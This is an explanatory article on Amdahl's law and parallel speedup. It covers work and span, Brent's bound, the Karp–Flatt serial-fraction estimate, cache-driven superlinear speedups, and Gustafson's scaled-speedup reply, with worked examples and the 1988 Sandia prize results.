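# Amdahl's law and the removal of serial bottlenecks by new algorithms

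## Speedup, total work and the longest chain of steps

Parallel computing means using several processors at once on one job. Amdahl's law is the best-known limit on the speedup this can give. Under the law, the part of a job that processors cannot share caps how much faster the whole job can run. The law began as a rule about computer design, and people now also cite it when they ask whether running a great many AI systems at once could speed up research. Its terms are easiest to learn from a job small enough to do by hand.

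One person adding the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6 in order gets the running totals 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31. That is seven additions, so if each addition takes one step, the job takes seven steps. Four people can instead start by adding 3+1, 4+1, 5+9 and 2+6 at the same time, which leaves 4, 5, 14 and 8. Two of them then add 4+5 and 14+8, and one of them adds 9+22 to get 31. The group also makes seven additions, but it finishes in three steps.

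The speedup is the time a job takes before a change divided by the time it takes after, here 7/3, or about 2.3. The work is the total number of operations across all processors, which is seven whether the numbers are added in order or in pairs. The span is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before it. Adding in order has a span of seven, because every running total needs the previous one, while adding in pairs has a span of three. In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs draw the same kind of tree of additions for sixteen numbers, with a work of 15 and a span (which they call "depth") of 4.

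Computer scientists describe how time grows with n, the size of the input. When the input doubles, a time of n doubles, but a time of log n, the number of halvings that bring n down to 1, increases by only one step. O(n) means "at most some fixed multiple of n, once n is large", so the notation ignores constant factors. Adding n numbers in order has a span of O(n), and adding them in pairs has a span of O(log n). For 1,024 numbers, the spans are 1,023 steps and 10 steps, respectively.

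### One job sooner, or more jobs per hour

Speedup in this sense applies to a single job. The time one job takes is its latency, and the number of jobs a system completes per hour is its throughput. Extra processors can raise throughput without changing latency. *CSE560 Performance*, a set of course slides from Washington University in St. Louis, compares a car that carries 5 people at 60 miles an hour with a bus that carries 60 people at 20 miles an hour, both on a ten-mile route. The car's passengers arrive after 10 minutes and the bus's after 30, but if both vehicles drive back empty for the next load, the car moves 15 people an hour and the bus moves 60.

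*Understanding Parallelism*, a 2006 draft chapter from a University of Washington course, points out that more processors let a web server answer more requests at once but don't get a page to any single visitor sooner.

Whether latency or total work matters more depends on the use. Blelloch and Maggs give weather forecasting as an example where latency matters, since a forecast is useful only if it is ready before the weather it predicts. For most purposes they consider total work more important, because the price of computer time is roughly proportional to the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. For example, the four people adding in pairs use twelve person-steps for seven additions, and three of them have nothing to do in the last step.

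### How fast N processors can go

N processors can perform at most N operations in one step, so the time is at least the work divided by N. The time is also at least the span, because adding processors cannot shorten a chain in which each operation waits for the one before it. The chapter *Parallel Algorithms* in the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* calls these bounds the work law and the span law. Together they imply that the speedup cannot exceed the work divided by the span, however many processors are used. This ratio is called the parallelism of the computation, and it is about 2.3 for eight numbers and about 102 for 1,024. *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?* notes that Amdahl's law is the special case in which a fixed share of the work has to be on the chain.

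The work law holds as long as the one-processor and N-processor times belong to the same algorithm. A reported speedup above N usually means that they belong to different ones. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University describe a search with such a speedup. In a small version, the object is in the seventh of eight boxes. One person opening the boxes in order needs seven looks. Four people who take two neighbouring boxes each find it on their first look, because the seventh box is the first of the fourth person's pair, so the speedup is seven. But the four people opened four boxes between them, and one person who tried boxes 1, 3, 5 and 7 first would also need four looks.

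Lower bounds alone leave open how close a real schedule can come to them. In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, settled this with a short lemma:

time on N processors ≤ span + (work − span)/N

This is never more than work/N plus span, which is how textbooks usually state Brent's bound. The proof starts with the schedule that unlimited processors would follow and runs each step on N processors. A step with s operations then takes s/N rounds, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one round per step, and the number of steps is the span. The figures for the eight numbers are as follows.

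| Processors | Work / N | Span | Actual time, adding in pairs | Brent's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

Going from four processors to eight gains nothing, since the span already sets the time.

Nobody has to plan the rounds in advance. The textbook chapter proves that any scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run finishes within work/N plus the span. Each step in which every processor is busy completes N operations, so there are at most work/N such steps. In any other step, every ready operation runs, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one operation, so the number of these steps is at most the span. Even a perfect scheduler needs at least the larger of work/N and the span, and their sum is at most twice the larger, so such a scheduler never takes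 more than twice the best possible time. Chen (2025), in the MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, gives the rule of thumb that the speedup will be close to N if there is about ten times as much parallelism as there are processors.

The shortest possible span is not always worth the extra processors. *Understanding Parallelism* works through the addition of 10,000 numbers. Pairing from the start takes 14 steps and 5,000 processors. If the processors first add up blocks of ten numbers serially and then combine the subtotals in pairs, 500 processors finish in 28 steps. That is twice the time with a tenth of the processors, and not far above the work law's minimum of 20 steps for 500 processors. Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, note that real machines usually have few processors relative to the amount of work, so work/N dominates the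 running time. The span shows how far additional processors could still help.

All these bounds describe an idealised machine. Brent ignores the time processors spend fetching data and communicating, and the textbook chapter assumes that processors are equally fast and scheduling takes no time. These delays can undo the gain. In *Introduction to Parallel & Distributed Algorithms*, Burch (2009) has each of N processors add up its own segment of a list of n numbers, which leaves N subtotals to combine. If one processor collects them all, the total time is O(n/N + N). Combining them in pairs reduces it to O(n/N + log N). Burch warns that on a badly designed network that can pass only one message at a time, the pairwise method also takes O(n/N + N).

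### Program, algorithm and problem

A problem specifies the answer for each input, such as the sum for a list of n numbers. An algorithm is a method for finding that answer, and a program is code that makes a machine carry out the method. People call all three "serial", but calling a problem serial is a much stronger claim than calling a program serial.

A program can be serial just because of how someone wrote it. In a four-line example from *Understanding Parallelism*, the first line stores a + 1 under the name "sum" and the second multiplies it by one factor. The third line stores b + 1 under the same name and the fourth multiplies that by another factor. The second pair of lines has to wait for the first, or it would overwrite a value still in use. If the two sums have different names, both pairs can run at once, though this takes one extra word of memory. Renaming cannot remove the wait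 inside each pair, because each multiplication uses the sum from the line before it.

In the usual loop for adding a list, every pass needs the previous running total, and renaming cannot remove that dependency. But the problem does not require adding the numbers in that order. Addition is associative, meaning that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), so the numbers can be added in pairs instead. (On a computer that rounds its results, regrouping may change the last digits.) The span therefore depends on the algorithm, and for eight numbers it falls from seven with the loop to three with pairwise addition.

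Sorting shows the same thing on a less trivial problem. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, start with the obvious plan: divide the list among the processors, let each sort its part, then merge the sorted parts two at a time. A single processor does the last merge, which covers the whole list, so the time stays at O(n) however many processors are used. Their second algorithm avoids merging by using n² processors to compare every item with every other. It then counts how many others each item exceeds, which gives the item's place in the final order. This takes O(log n) time but about n² operations, where a good serial sort needs about n log n. Blelloch and Maggs avoid the extra work by returning to the plan of sorting parts and merging them, but with a parallel merge instead of a serial one. This cuts the span to O(log n log log n) and leaves the work at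 O(n log n).

Brent's main theorem also shortens the span by adding work. In an expression such as a + b(c + d(e + f)), each bracket can be evaluated only after the one inside it, so working from the inside out gives a chain nearly as long as the expression. Brent showed how to rewrite any expression of n terms, with additions, multiplications and divisions nested to any depth, so that N processors can evaluate it in time 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/N. This removes the long chain, but the rewritten form may need close to ten times as many operations. With ten processors or fewer, the formula gives a time no shorter than one processor would take to do the n − 1 operations in the original expression.

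Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no precise rule can decide when two programs express the same algorithm. They give the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which one program can carry out by division and another by repeated subtraction. Whether these are two algorithms or one is open to debate, and Blass et al. argue that the answer can depend on what the algorithm is for. For running time on many processors, a difference in span is reason enough to count two methods as different algorithms.

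A claim about a problem has to cover every algorithm that solves it, including those nobody has found yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that complexity theory rates a problem by its most efficient algorithm. *Understanding Parallelism* accordingly reserves "inherently sequential" for problems where all algorithms have limited parallelism. Such claims are sometimes easy to prove. Each addition joins two values, so after k steps a result can depend on at most 2ᵏ of the inputs. Adding n numbers two at a time therefore takes at least log₂ n steps by any method, as Brent points out, so the pairwise tree is optimal. For most problems no such simple argument is available, and theorists rely on indirect evidence stated in terms of the classes P and NC.

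Intuition is a poor substitute for proof that a problem is inherently serial. Burch gives the example of adding two very long numbers. An algorithm built on a scan, a parallel way of computing running totals, does this in O(n/N + log N) time, even though each column in the schoolbook method seems to need the carry from the column before.

The same confusion turns up when people apply Amdahl's law. In a comment thread on a Stanford University (2021) lecture page, one commenter explains that a piece of code is strictly sequential as written, so it can have no speedup under the law, but that a rewritten version could do the same computation in O(log n). The other replies that they had taken the law to be about "the semantics of a program and not its actual instruction sequence". Someone who says that a task is serial and that more processors will not help may therefore mean the program, the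 algorithm or the problem.

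## What Amdahl's law says and what it assumes

Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* defended the single fast processor against proposals to join many processors together. Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, based his argument on ten years of statistics about the work that computers did. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, and this share had hardly changed over that period. He thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share, but that cutting it to a third of its level was highly improbable. Because the housekeeping "appears to be sequential", he doubted that parallel processing could help with it. He concluded that a parallel machine could reach at most five to seven times the sequential rate.

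He did not show the arithmetic, but he probably reasoned as follows. Half of 40% is 20%, and if a fifth of a job takes as long as before, the whole job can run at most five times as fast. A third of 40% is 13.3%, which would limit the speedup to 7.5.

Besides housekeeping, Amdahl pointed to the irregularity of real physical problems. Their boundaries were irregular, their interiors were uneven, and the calculation at each point could depend on conditions around it. He estimated that these complications would make a parallel machine roughly three to ten times slower than it would be on a simplified version of the problem. He then compared three designs, one of them with 32 arithmetic units under a single stream of instructions, and plotted their performance against the share of instructions that permit parallelism. He thought the most probable case was 25% housekeeping, with 10% of the problem's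 own operations forced to be sequential.

Amdahl made this case in words and one graph, without a formula. He gave no argument that housekeeping had to be sequential. His phrase "appears to be sequential" describes the programs and operating systems of the 1960s. Wolfe (2015), a compiler engineer at Nvidia, thinks Amdahl's estimate of the sequential share is much too high. In his column *Compilers and More*, he points out that programmers have since learned to write highly parallel programs.

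The formula comes from the talk accompanying the paper. Amdahl (2007), in *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law*, recalled that IBM had asked him to compare a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a proposed computer with one instruction unit driving many arithmetic units. He wrote the speedup from 16 arithmetic units as (S + P)/(S + P/16), where S is the share of the job that must run sequentially and P the share that can run in parallel. Nobody in the audience challenged the formula, though some thought he should have considered jobs more than 50% parallel.

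HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015) calls this a standard engineering formula for a fixed job done at two speeds. It credits the name "Amdahl's law" to Willis Ware, who used it in a RAND report three years after the talk. Amdahl never called the formula a law. He considered it an upper limit for a computer with one instruction unit, running under the operating systems of the time.

### The formula and its general form

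Suppose a job takes time T on one processor, and f is the serial fraction. On N processors the serial part still takes fT. The rest takes (1 − f)T/N, if the processors share it equally. Dividing T by the sum of these two times gives the speedup:

S(N) = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

As N grows, (1 − f)/N shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches 1/f.

If 5 minutes of a 100-minute job are serial, f is 0.05. Twenty processors need 5 minutes for the serial part and 4.75 for the rest, so they finish in 9.75 minutes, a speedup of 10.3. A thousand processors finish in about 5.1 minutes, a speedup of 19.6. The job can't take less than 5 minutes however many processors it uses, so the speedup can't exceed 20. Twenty processors already reach about half of that limit, and adding 980 more doesn't quite double the speedup.

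In Amdahl's probable case, 25% of the job is housekeeping and 10% of the remaining 75% is also sequential, so f = 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325. The ceiling is about 3.1, and his 32 arithmetic units would reach 2.9. (If he meant 10% of all operations, f is 0.35 and the ceiling is 2.9.)

| Processors | Speedup, f = 0.05 | Speedup, f = 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.0 |
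| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.1 |
| No limit | 20 | 3.1 |

A measured speedup also puts an upper limit on f. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026), a comparison of three server systems, includes a plasma simulation that ran 76.6 times as fast on 128 cores (processors that share a chip) as on one. If the law holds for this program, its serial part took at most 1/76.6 of the single-core time, or 1.3%. That is far below the 32.5% that Amdahl thought probable, even though the program simulates a physical system, the type of work he had in mind.

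The derivation works for any change that speeds up part of a job. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if someone makes that function infinitely fast, the program runs at most four times as fast. When several parts speed up by different factors, Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, gives the general form:

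speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Each w is a part's share of the original running time, and each s is the factor by which that part speeds up. The overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the s values, weighted by the w values. Amdahl's law is the case with two parts, a serial one with w = f and s = 1, and a parallel one with w = 1 − f and s = N.

Suppose a 100-minute job consists of 50 minutes of calculation, 30 of reading data and 20 of writing results. A new machine calculates ten times as fast, reads twice as fast and writes no faster. The job now takes 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 minutes, a speedup of 2.5. Averaging 10, 2 and 1, weighted by the original times, would give 5.8, which is far too high because the total time is the sum of the parts' times, and speeding up a part that is already short saves few minutes.

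### Where the law is too pessimistic

The formula is exact if its conditions hold. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) lists three: identical processors, scaling by adding more of them, and a fixed split between serial and parallel work. The job and the algorithm must also stay the same, the serial and parallel parts must not run at the same time, and communication must take no time. Real programs break all of these conditions, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the speedup.

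Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size when the computer gets faster. But a weather service, as Wolfe points out, has perhaps two to four hours to produce its daily forecast, and it will use a faster computer to make a more precise forecast in the same time. The law correctly gives the limit on how much sooner the old forecast could be ready, but the weather service wants to know how much larger a forecast it can run. John Gustafson's rival formula starts from that question.

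The algorithm may also change. For the loop that adds numbers in order, f is 1 and the law allows no speedup, but adding 1,024 numbers in pairs gives a speedup of about 102. The law's limit is correct for the loop but is a poor guide to what a different algorithm can do. A new algorithm can also give less speedup than expected if it needs more operations. Ignoring constant factors, the sort that compares every item with every other would need around a hundred processors to match one processor running a good serial sort on 1,024 items.

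*Integrating Amdahl-like Laws and Divisible Load Theory* (2019) states that the law also assumes serial and parallel execution do not overlap in time. Imagine a 100-minute job with 80 minutes of calculation, which 16 processors can share, and 20 minutes of writing results to a file, which must be done serially. If writing starts only after the calculation ends, the job takes 5 + 20 = 25 minutes, and the speedup is 4. But if the results come in small batches, an extra processor can write one batch while the others calculate the next. The job then takes little more than 20 minutes, for a speedup of nearly 5.

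If the serial and parallel parts overlap perfectly, the running time is that of the longer part instead of their sum. This can at most double the speed, and the ceiling of 1/f does not change. Amdahl allowed for overlap in 1967, when he wrote that his limit of five to seven would apply "even if the housekeeping were done in a separate processor".

#### Speedups above N

Under Amdahl's formula, N processors never give a speedup above N. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (Gunther, 2011) shows that bounds based on the longest chain of steps also formally exclude speedups above N. Programmers still report such speedups, and according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the two main ways to get them are to do disproportionately less work and to use disproportionately more resources.

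When several people split up a search, they can get lucky and do less work in total than one person would. This is how four people opening eight boxes found the object seven times as fast as one person. Wolfe points out that such luck averages out over many searches. If two people look for a number in a phone book, one starting at the front and the other in the middle, the speedup on a single search can be 1 or several hundred, but the average is 2.

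The extra resource is usually cache, a small memory close to the processor that can be ten or more times as fast as main memory. When eight cores split a job, each handles about an eighth of the data. If that eighth fits in a core's cache but the whole does not, each core works faster than a single core would on the whole job. The formula doesn't account for this because it counts only processors. Amdahl gave his talk before there were computers with caches; according to Wolfe, the first was an IBM model of 1968.

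*Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* measured this effect in a simulation of air flowing around a simplified car. On an Intel system with 112 cores, the program ran 9.74 times as fast on 8 cores as on one, and 18.3 times as fast on 16. On 32 cores the speedup was 29.3, below the number of cores. *COMMET* (2025), which describes software for simulating materials, reports speedups above N within one machine. They disappeared when the job ran across several machines, because messages between machines take longer.

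Ristov, Prodan and colleagues, in *Superlinear Speedup in HPC Systems* (2016), add that a shared cache can help, because when one core fetches a value from main memory, the others can then read it from the cache. They cite tests in which the speedup of matrix multiplication exceeded N on an AMD processor but not on an Intel one. They suspect that the AMD processor had more to gain because its main memory was slower relative to its cache.

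Wolfe argues for retiring the law because of the cache effect and other broken assumptions. That seems too strong. Extra caches can cut the parallel part to less than 1/N of its original time, but the serial part still runs on one processor with one cache. So a speedup above N is no reason to expect one above 1/f.

### Where the law is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the parallel part can be divided evenly among N processors, however large N is, but real work comes in pieces that may not divide evenly. Amdahl admitted in 2007 that his formula overstated the performance of the Illiac IV, which could use all 16 arithmetic units fully only on lists whose length was a multiple of 16. A list of 17 items needs two rounds, and 15 units are idle in the second. The speedup is therefore 17/2 = 8.5, whereas the law gives 16 when there is no serial part (f = 0).

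The serial part can also grow with N, for example when each processor adds up a segment of a list and one of them then adds up all the subtotals. For 10,000 numbers, 100 processors need about 100 steps to add their segments and 100 more to combine the results, a speedup of 50. With 1,000 processors, the segments take only 10 steps but the subtotals take about 1,000, and the speedup falls to 10. Someone who calculated f from the run on 100 processors would get 1% and expect a speedup of about 90 on 1,000.

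Communication and coordination take time even when no part of the job is serial. Mohammadiporshokooh, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Optimizing the Performance of HPX's Parallel Algorithms*, propose an "Overhead Law" for a loop that divides perfectly among N cores but costs a fixed time T₀ to run in parallel:

T_N = T₁/N + T₀

T₁ is the loop's time on one core, without the overhead T₀. Suppose T₀ is one millisecond. On 40 cores, a loop with T₁ of 40 milliseconds takes 1 + 1 = 2 milliseconds, so the speedup is 20, while Amdahl's law with f = 0 gives 40. A loop with T₁ of one millisecond takes slightly longer on 40 cores than on one. To get 95% of the ideal speedup, each core's share of the work must take at least 19 times as long as the overhead.

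Mohammadiporshokooh and colleagues timed a program that calculates the differences between neighbouring items in a list, on a machine with 40 cores. The program processed short lists fastest on a few cores, and only long lists benefited from many. Their software therefore estimates the work and the overhead before choosing how many cores to use.

On real machines, adding cores can slow a job down, because the cores compete for memory and have more messages to exchange. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* timed the airflow simulation on a 64-core machine at 275 seconds on 56 cores and 285 seconds on all 64. An astrophysics simulation on a 144-core machine took 22.6 seconds on 112 cores and 23.6 seconds on all 144. Amdahl's formula can't produce such a result because it treats the overhead as fixed, so an extra processor always helps at least a little unless the whole job is serial.

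### Estimating the serial fraction from timings

Programmers seldom know f in advance, but they can time a program on one processor and on N. Karp and Flatt proposed a measure based on such timings in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990). It comes from solving Amdahl's formula for f, with S as the measured speedup:

f = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

For example, the airflow simulation on the 144-core machine, an Nvidia Grace, had a speedup of 7.56 on 8 cores. Since 1/7.56 is 0.1323 and 1/8 is 0.125, f = 0.0073/0.875, or about 0.8%. The same calculation for larger numbers of cores gives the following estimates.

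| Cores | Measured speedup | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.56 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 13.9 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 20.9 | 1.7% |
| 64 | 28.0 | 2.0% |
| 144 | 31.4 | 2.5% |

All five estimates would be about the same if the loss came only from a fixed serial part, but they triple. With f at 0.8%, the law gives a speedup of 66 on 144 cores, more than twice the measured one. Waiting for memory is a likely cause. This simulation is memory-intensive, and in a separate test on the same machine, 144 cores together moved data only 23 times as fast as one core.

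The Karp–Flatt formula therefore gives an effective serial fraction, which includes every loss that keeps the speedup below N. In his 1967 paper, for example, Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do 1.8 times the work of one, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at the same moment. The formula turns this into f = (1/1.8 − 1/2)/(1/2), or 11%, and a maximum speedup of nine. But Amdahl's estimate involved no serial part. The whole loss came from memory conflicts, which a different memory design might reduce.

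A steady estimate can also be misleading. Under the Overhead Law, a loop with no serial part and an overhead of 1% of its single-core time gives an estimate of 1.1% on 16 cores and 1.0% on 1,000, much like a program with a true serial part of about 1%. A rising estimate is therefore evidence of growing overhead or of work that doesn't divide evenly, but a steady one doesn't show that any step depends on another, so a programmer has to check the steps themselves.

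The estimate can be negative. On 8 cores of the Intel system, the speedup was 9.74, which gives an f of −2.6%. No program has a negative serial part, so the figure means only that cache or some other effect outweighed all the losses.

Measured speedup also depends on the baseline. As a graduate student, Wolfe simulated parallel programs that were often far slower on one processor than the ordinary sequential versions. His group started measuring speedup against the parallel program on one processor, which made the results look better. He now calls this "really stupid", since the sequential program has none of the parallel program's overhead. If a parallel program takes 200 seconds on one processor and 25 seconds on 16, the speedup by this method is 8. If the sequential program takes 100 seconds, the true speedup is 4, and the estimate of f rises from 6.7% to 20%.

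### Shortening the serial part

Amdahl drew "a fairly obvious conclusion" from his figures: effort spent on high parallel speeds is wasted unless sequential speeds improve by nearly as much. By the formula, when a thousand processors run the 100-minute job with 5 serial minutes, the serial part takes up 98% of the running time. Adding another thousand processors would save about three seconds, while making the serial part twice as fast would save two and a half minutes and raise the maximum speedup from 20 to 40. On a single processor, speeding up the rest of the job matters more, because the serial part takes only 5% of the time.

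One way to speed up the serial part is to run it on a faster processor. In *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (2008), Hill and Marty calculated the possible gain from this on a chip with room for 1,024 small cores, running a program that is 99% parallel. With 1,024 identical small cores, the law gives a speedup of 91, close to the ceiling of 100. They then considered replacing some of the small cores with a single large one. A large core uses its space less efficiently. In their model, one that takes the space of 256 small cores is only 16 times as fast as a small core.

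This is still a good trade. The large core does the serial 1% in a sixteenth of the time, then joins the 768 remaining small cores for the parallel part. The speedup is about 530, even though the chip's combined speed on parallel work has fallen by almost a quarter. The ceiling is now 1,600. If a chip could devote all its hardware to one fast core during the serial part and then split it into small cores again, the bound would be 782. Hill and Marty note in their retrospective that Intel processors do something similar on a modest scale by running one core at a higher speed while others are idle.

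In 1967 Amdahl expected single processors to keep improving. He admitted that it was hard to foresee how designers would remove the remaining bottlenecks, but they had overcome every earlier one. He was right for nearly 40 years, but progress slowed in the mid-2000s. Hill and Marty estimated that by 2017 a single core was about 20 times slower than it would have been if speeds had kept doubling every 18 months after 2003. Programmers can no longer count on faster hardware to shorten the serial part of a program, so it is more worthwhile to look for an algorithm with less serial work.

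## Larger problems on more processors: Gustafson's reply

In the mid-1980s companies began to announce computers with hundreds or thousands of processors, and sceptics cited Amdahl's law against them. In 1985 Alan Karp, a scientist at IBM, went to a conference where speakers discussed machines with 1,000 and 4,000 processors and a proposed one with a million. Nobody had yet shown a reasonable speedup even on much smaller machines, so Karp offered $100 to the first person to demonstrate a speedup of at least 200 on scientific programs before the end of 1995. Bell, Bailey and colleagues recount in *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize* that Karp told a reporter he was offering the prize because he didn't think anyone could do it, and that it was only $100 because somebody might.

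The challenge was in effect a bet about the serial fraction. Denning (1988) points out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that a speedup limit of 200 means practical programs are at least 0.5% serial.

Dongarra, Karp and Kennedy reprint Karp's rules in *The Gordon Bell Awards for 1987*. The machine had to run three different programs, each a complete job with all its input and output. Jobs that split into independent pieces did not count. Contestants had to run the same problem on one processor and on many, and to use the best sequential algorithm for the single processor. They were also supposed to give the single processor enough memory, because Karp wanted to measure the benefit of the extra processors, not of extra memory.

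Gordon Bell, who headed the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, added a yearly prize of $1,000 for the best speedup. He too doubted that anyone would reach 200. In slides about the prize, Bell (2017) gives his 1987 predictions as a speedup of 10 by 1992 and 100 by 1997. The judges expected the first winner to reach no more than 50, and most entries reported speedups between 2.5 and 16.

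### The Sandia results

Robert Benner, John Gustafson and Gary Montry of Sandia National Laboratories won both prizes in March 1988. Their machine, an NCUBE/ten, had 1,024 processors, each with 512 kilobytes of memory and direct links to ten others. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) describes the three programs. One follows a wave as it passes a barrier, another simulates an unstable flow of gas, and the third calculates how a beam bends under a load. All three cover a region with a grid and give each processor one patch of it. At each step, a processor mostly needs values from the edges of neighbouring patches.

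The team measured two kinds of speedup. For the fixed-size speedup, they spread a problem small enough for one processor's memory over all 1,024 processors. For the scaled speedup, they gave each processor a subproblem as large as that whole problem, so the total problem size grew with the number of processors.

| Program | Fixed-size speedup | f, fixed-size job | Scaled speedup | f, scaled job |
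|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 637 | 0.06% | 1,020 | 0.0003% |
| Gas flow | 519 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.001% |
| Beam | 502 | 0.1% | 1,019 | 0.0005% |

The fixed-size results were enough to win because they kept the problem the same, as Karp required, and the smallest speedup was two and a half times his target. Amdahl's formula applies to them unchanged and implies serial fractions of 0.1% or less, whereas Amdahl had thought a fraction of about a third was probable.

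Serial steps made up only a small part of even that small fraction. The wave program took 12,780 seconds, or about three and a half hours, on one processor and 20 seconds on 1,024. Perfect division of the work would have taken 12.5 seconds. Of the 7.5 seconds lost, 4.2 came from shorter loops. Each processor had rows of 6 points instead of 192, so it spent relatively more time starting each loop. Messages between processors took another 2.6 seconds. Only the remaining 0.7 seconds, for loading the program and for input and output, resembled Amdahl's housekeeping.

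The team had to work to keep that last part short. Loading a 12,500-byte program onto 512 processors one at a time took 61 seconds. When each processor that had received the program passed it on to others, loading took 1.33 seconds. At the slower rate, loading the wave program onto all 1,024 processors would have taken about 100 seconds. That alone would have cut the speedup from 637 to little more than 100, well short of Karp's target.

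Gustafson and colleagues used a version of pairwise addition to sum one number from every processor in ten rounds. In each round, every processor exchanged its subtotal with a partner and added the two, so after the tenth round all 1,024 processors had the full sum and none had to send it to the others. They also reorganised the data in the gas program so that a step needed 48 pairs of messages instead of more than 400. So by changing the method, the programmers removed part of what a sceptic in 1985 would have counted in f.

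The scaled speedups are partly estimates. The enlarged wave problem had about 38 million grid points and needed 340 megabytes of memory, far more than any one processor had. The team therefore measured how long the processors spent idle or communicating, and calculated that a single processor with enough memory would need about five months. The 1,024 processors took 12,824 seconds, only 44 seconds more than one processor took for one patch. Dongarra and colleagues, who judged the prize, considered the scaled figures reliable because these two times were so close.

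### Gustafson's formula

Gustafson (1988) published a formula for scaled speedup in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* and credited it to his colleague Edwin Barsis. It works in the opposite direction from Amdahl's formula, starting with a job run on N processors and calculating how long it would have taken on one.

Call the running time on the parallel machine 1, and let s′ be the share of that time spent on serial parts. During the remaining 1 − s′, all N processors are busy. A single processor would need the same time s′ for the serial parts, but N times as long for the rest. Its total time, and therefore the speedup, is

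S = s′ + N(1 − s′)

With s′ = 0.01 and N = 1,024, this gives about 1,014. Amdahl's formula with f = 0.01 gives about 91.

The difference between these two numbers does not mean that one formula is wrong, but Gustafson's article encouraged that mistake. He gave the serial share of the Sandia programs as 0.4% to 0.8%, reported speedups above 1,000, and asked how this could be "when Amdahl's argument would predict otherwise". If those percentages were values of f, Amdahl's formula would give speedups of only about 110 to 200. According to Denning, major newspapers soon ran stories suggesting that someone had disproved a basic law of computing.

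But f is a share of the running time on one processor, while s′ is a share of the running time on N processors. Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, shows that Gustafson's percentages are values of s′. Converted to f, they become 0.0004% to 0.0008%, and Amdahl's formula then gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016, in line with those Gustafson reported.

Suppose, for example, that a weather forecast takes an hour on one processor, with 36 seconds of serial work and 3,564 seconds of calculation that processors can share. The weather service buys a machine with 1,024 processors. It can use the new machine to run the same forecast, or a more detailed one with 1,024 times as much shared calculation and the same 36 seconds of serial work.

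| | Old forecast | Detailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Time on one processor | 1 hour | 42 days |
| Time on 1,024 processors | 39.5 seconds | 1 hour |
| Speedup | 91 | 1,014 |
| f (share of one-processor time) | 1% | 0.001% |
| s′ (share of 1,024-processor time) | 91% | 1% |

Each formula gives the correct speedup for both jobs when used with the right fraction. For the detailed forecast, f is 36 seconds out of 42 days, or about 0.00001, and Amdahl's formula gives 1,014. For the old forecast, s′ is 36 seconds out of 39.5, and Gustafson's formula gives 91.

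This holds in general. The serial part takes time s′ and the whole job would take time S on one processor, so f = s′/S. The parallel share is then 1 − f = N(1 − s′)/S. Amdahl's denominator becomes

f + (1 − f)/N = s′/S + (1 − s′)/S = 1/S

and the speedup is S. Karbowski (2008), in *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited*, derives the same result and concludes that the popular claim that Gustafson overthrew Amdahl is a mistake. Denning had already said in 1988 that both kinds of speedup follow from Amdahl's law, with different assumptions about how the size of the job depends on the number of processors.

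Gustafson's straight line can also mislead, because it holds only if the job grows with each processor added. Under that condition, s′ stays the same and each new processor adds almost one unit of speedup, without end. As Shi points out, on a job of fixed size s′ rises with N, and the speedup flattens just as Amdahl's formula predicts.

#### When the serial part grows too

The scaled speedup is high because the serial part stays small while the rest of the job grows. Gustafson found that this held "as a first approximation" for program loading, input and output, and other serial bottlenecks at Sandia, but it need not hold elsewhere. If the 36 serial seconds in the weather example are spent writing results to a file, and the detailed forecast produces 1,024 times as many results, the writing takes over ten hours. Then f is still 1%, and the speedup is again 91, no matter how large the problem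 becomes.

Not all parallel work divides as neatly as a grid. Denning gives the example of a program that looks for shapes in a picture. Processors can search separate pieces of the picture for outlines, but they then have to join the outlines across pieces, and processors whose pieces contain few features have little to do. He answers "clearly no" to the question of whether the Sandia results will extend to all scientific problems.

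### A fixed job or a fixed time

Gustafson's reasoning suits a weather service that wants the most detail it can get in an hour, and a speedup limit of 91 would badly understate the value of its new machine. A flood-warning office that needs the same forecast as before, but within a minute, is in Amdahl's situation. The serial part takes 36 seconds, which leaves 24 for the rest of the calculation, so the office needs 149 processors. No number of processors could produce the forecast in half a minute, because the serial part alone takes longer than that.

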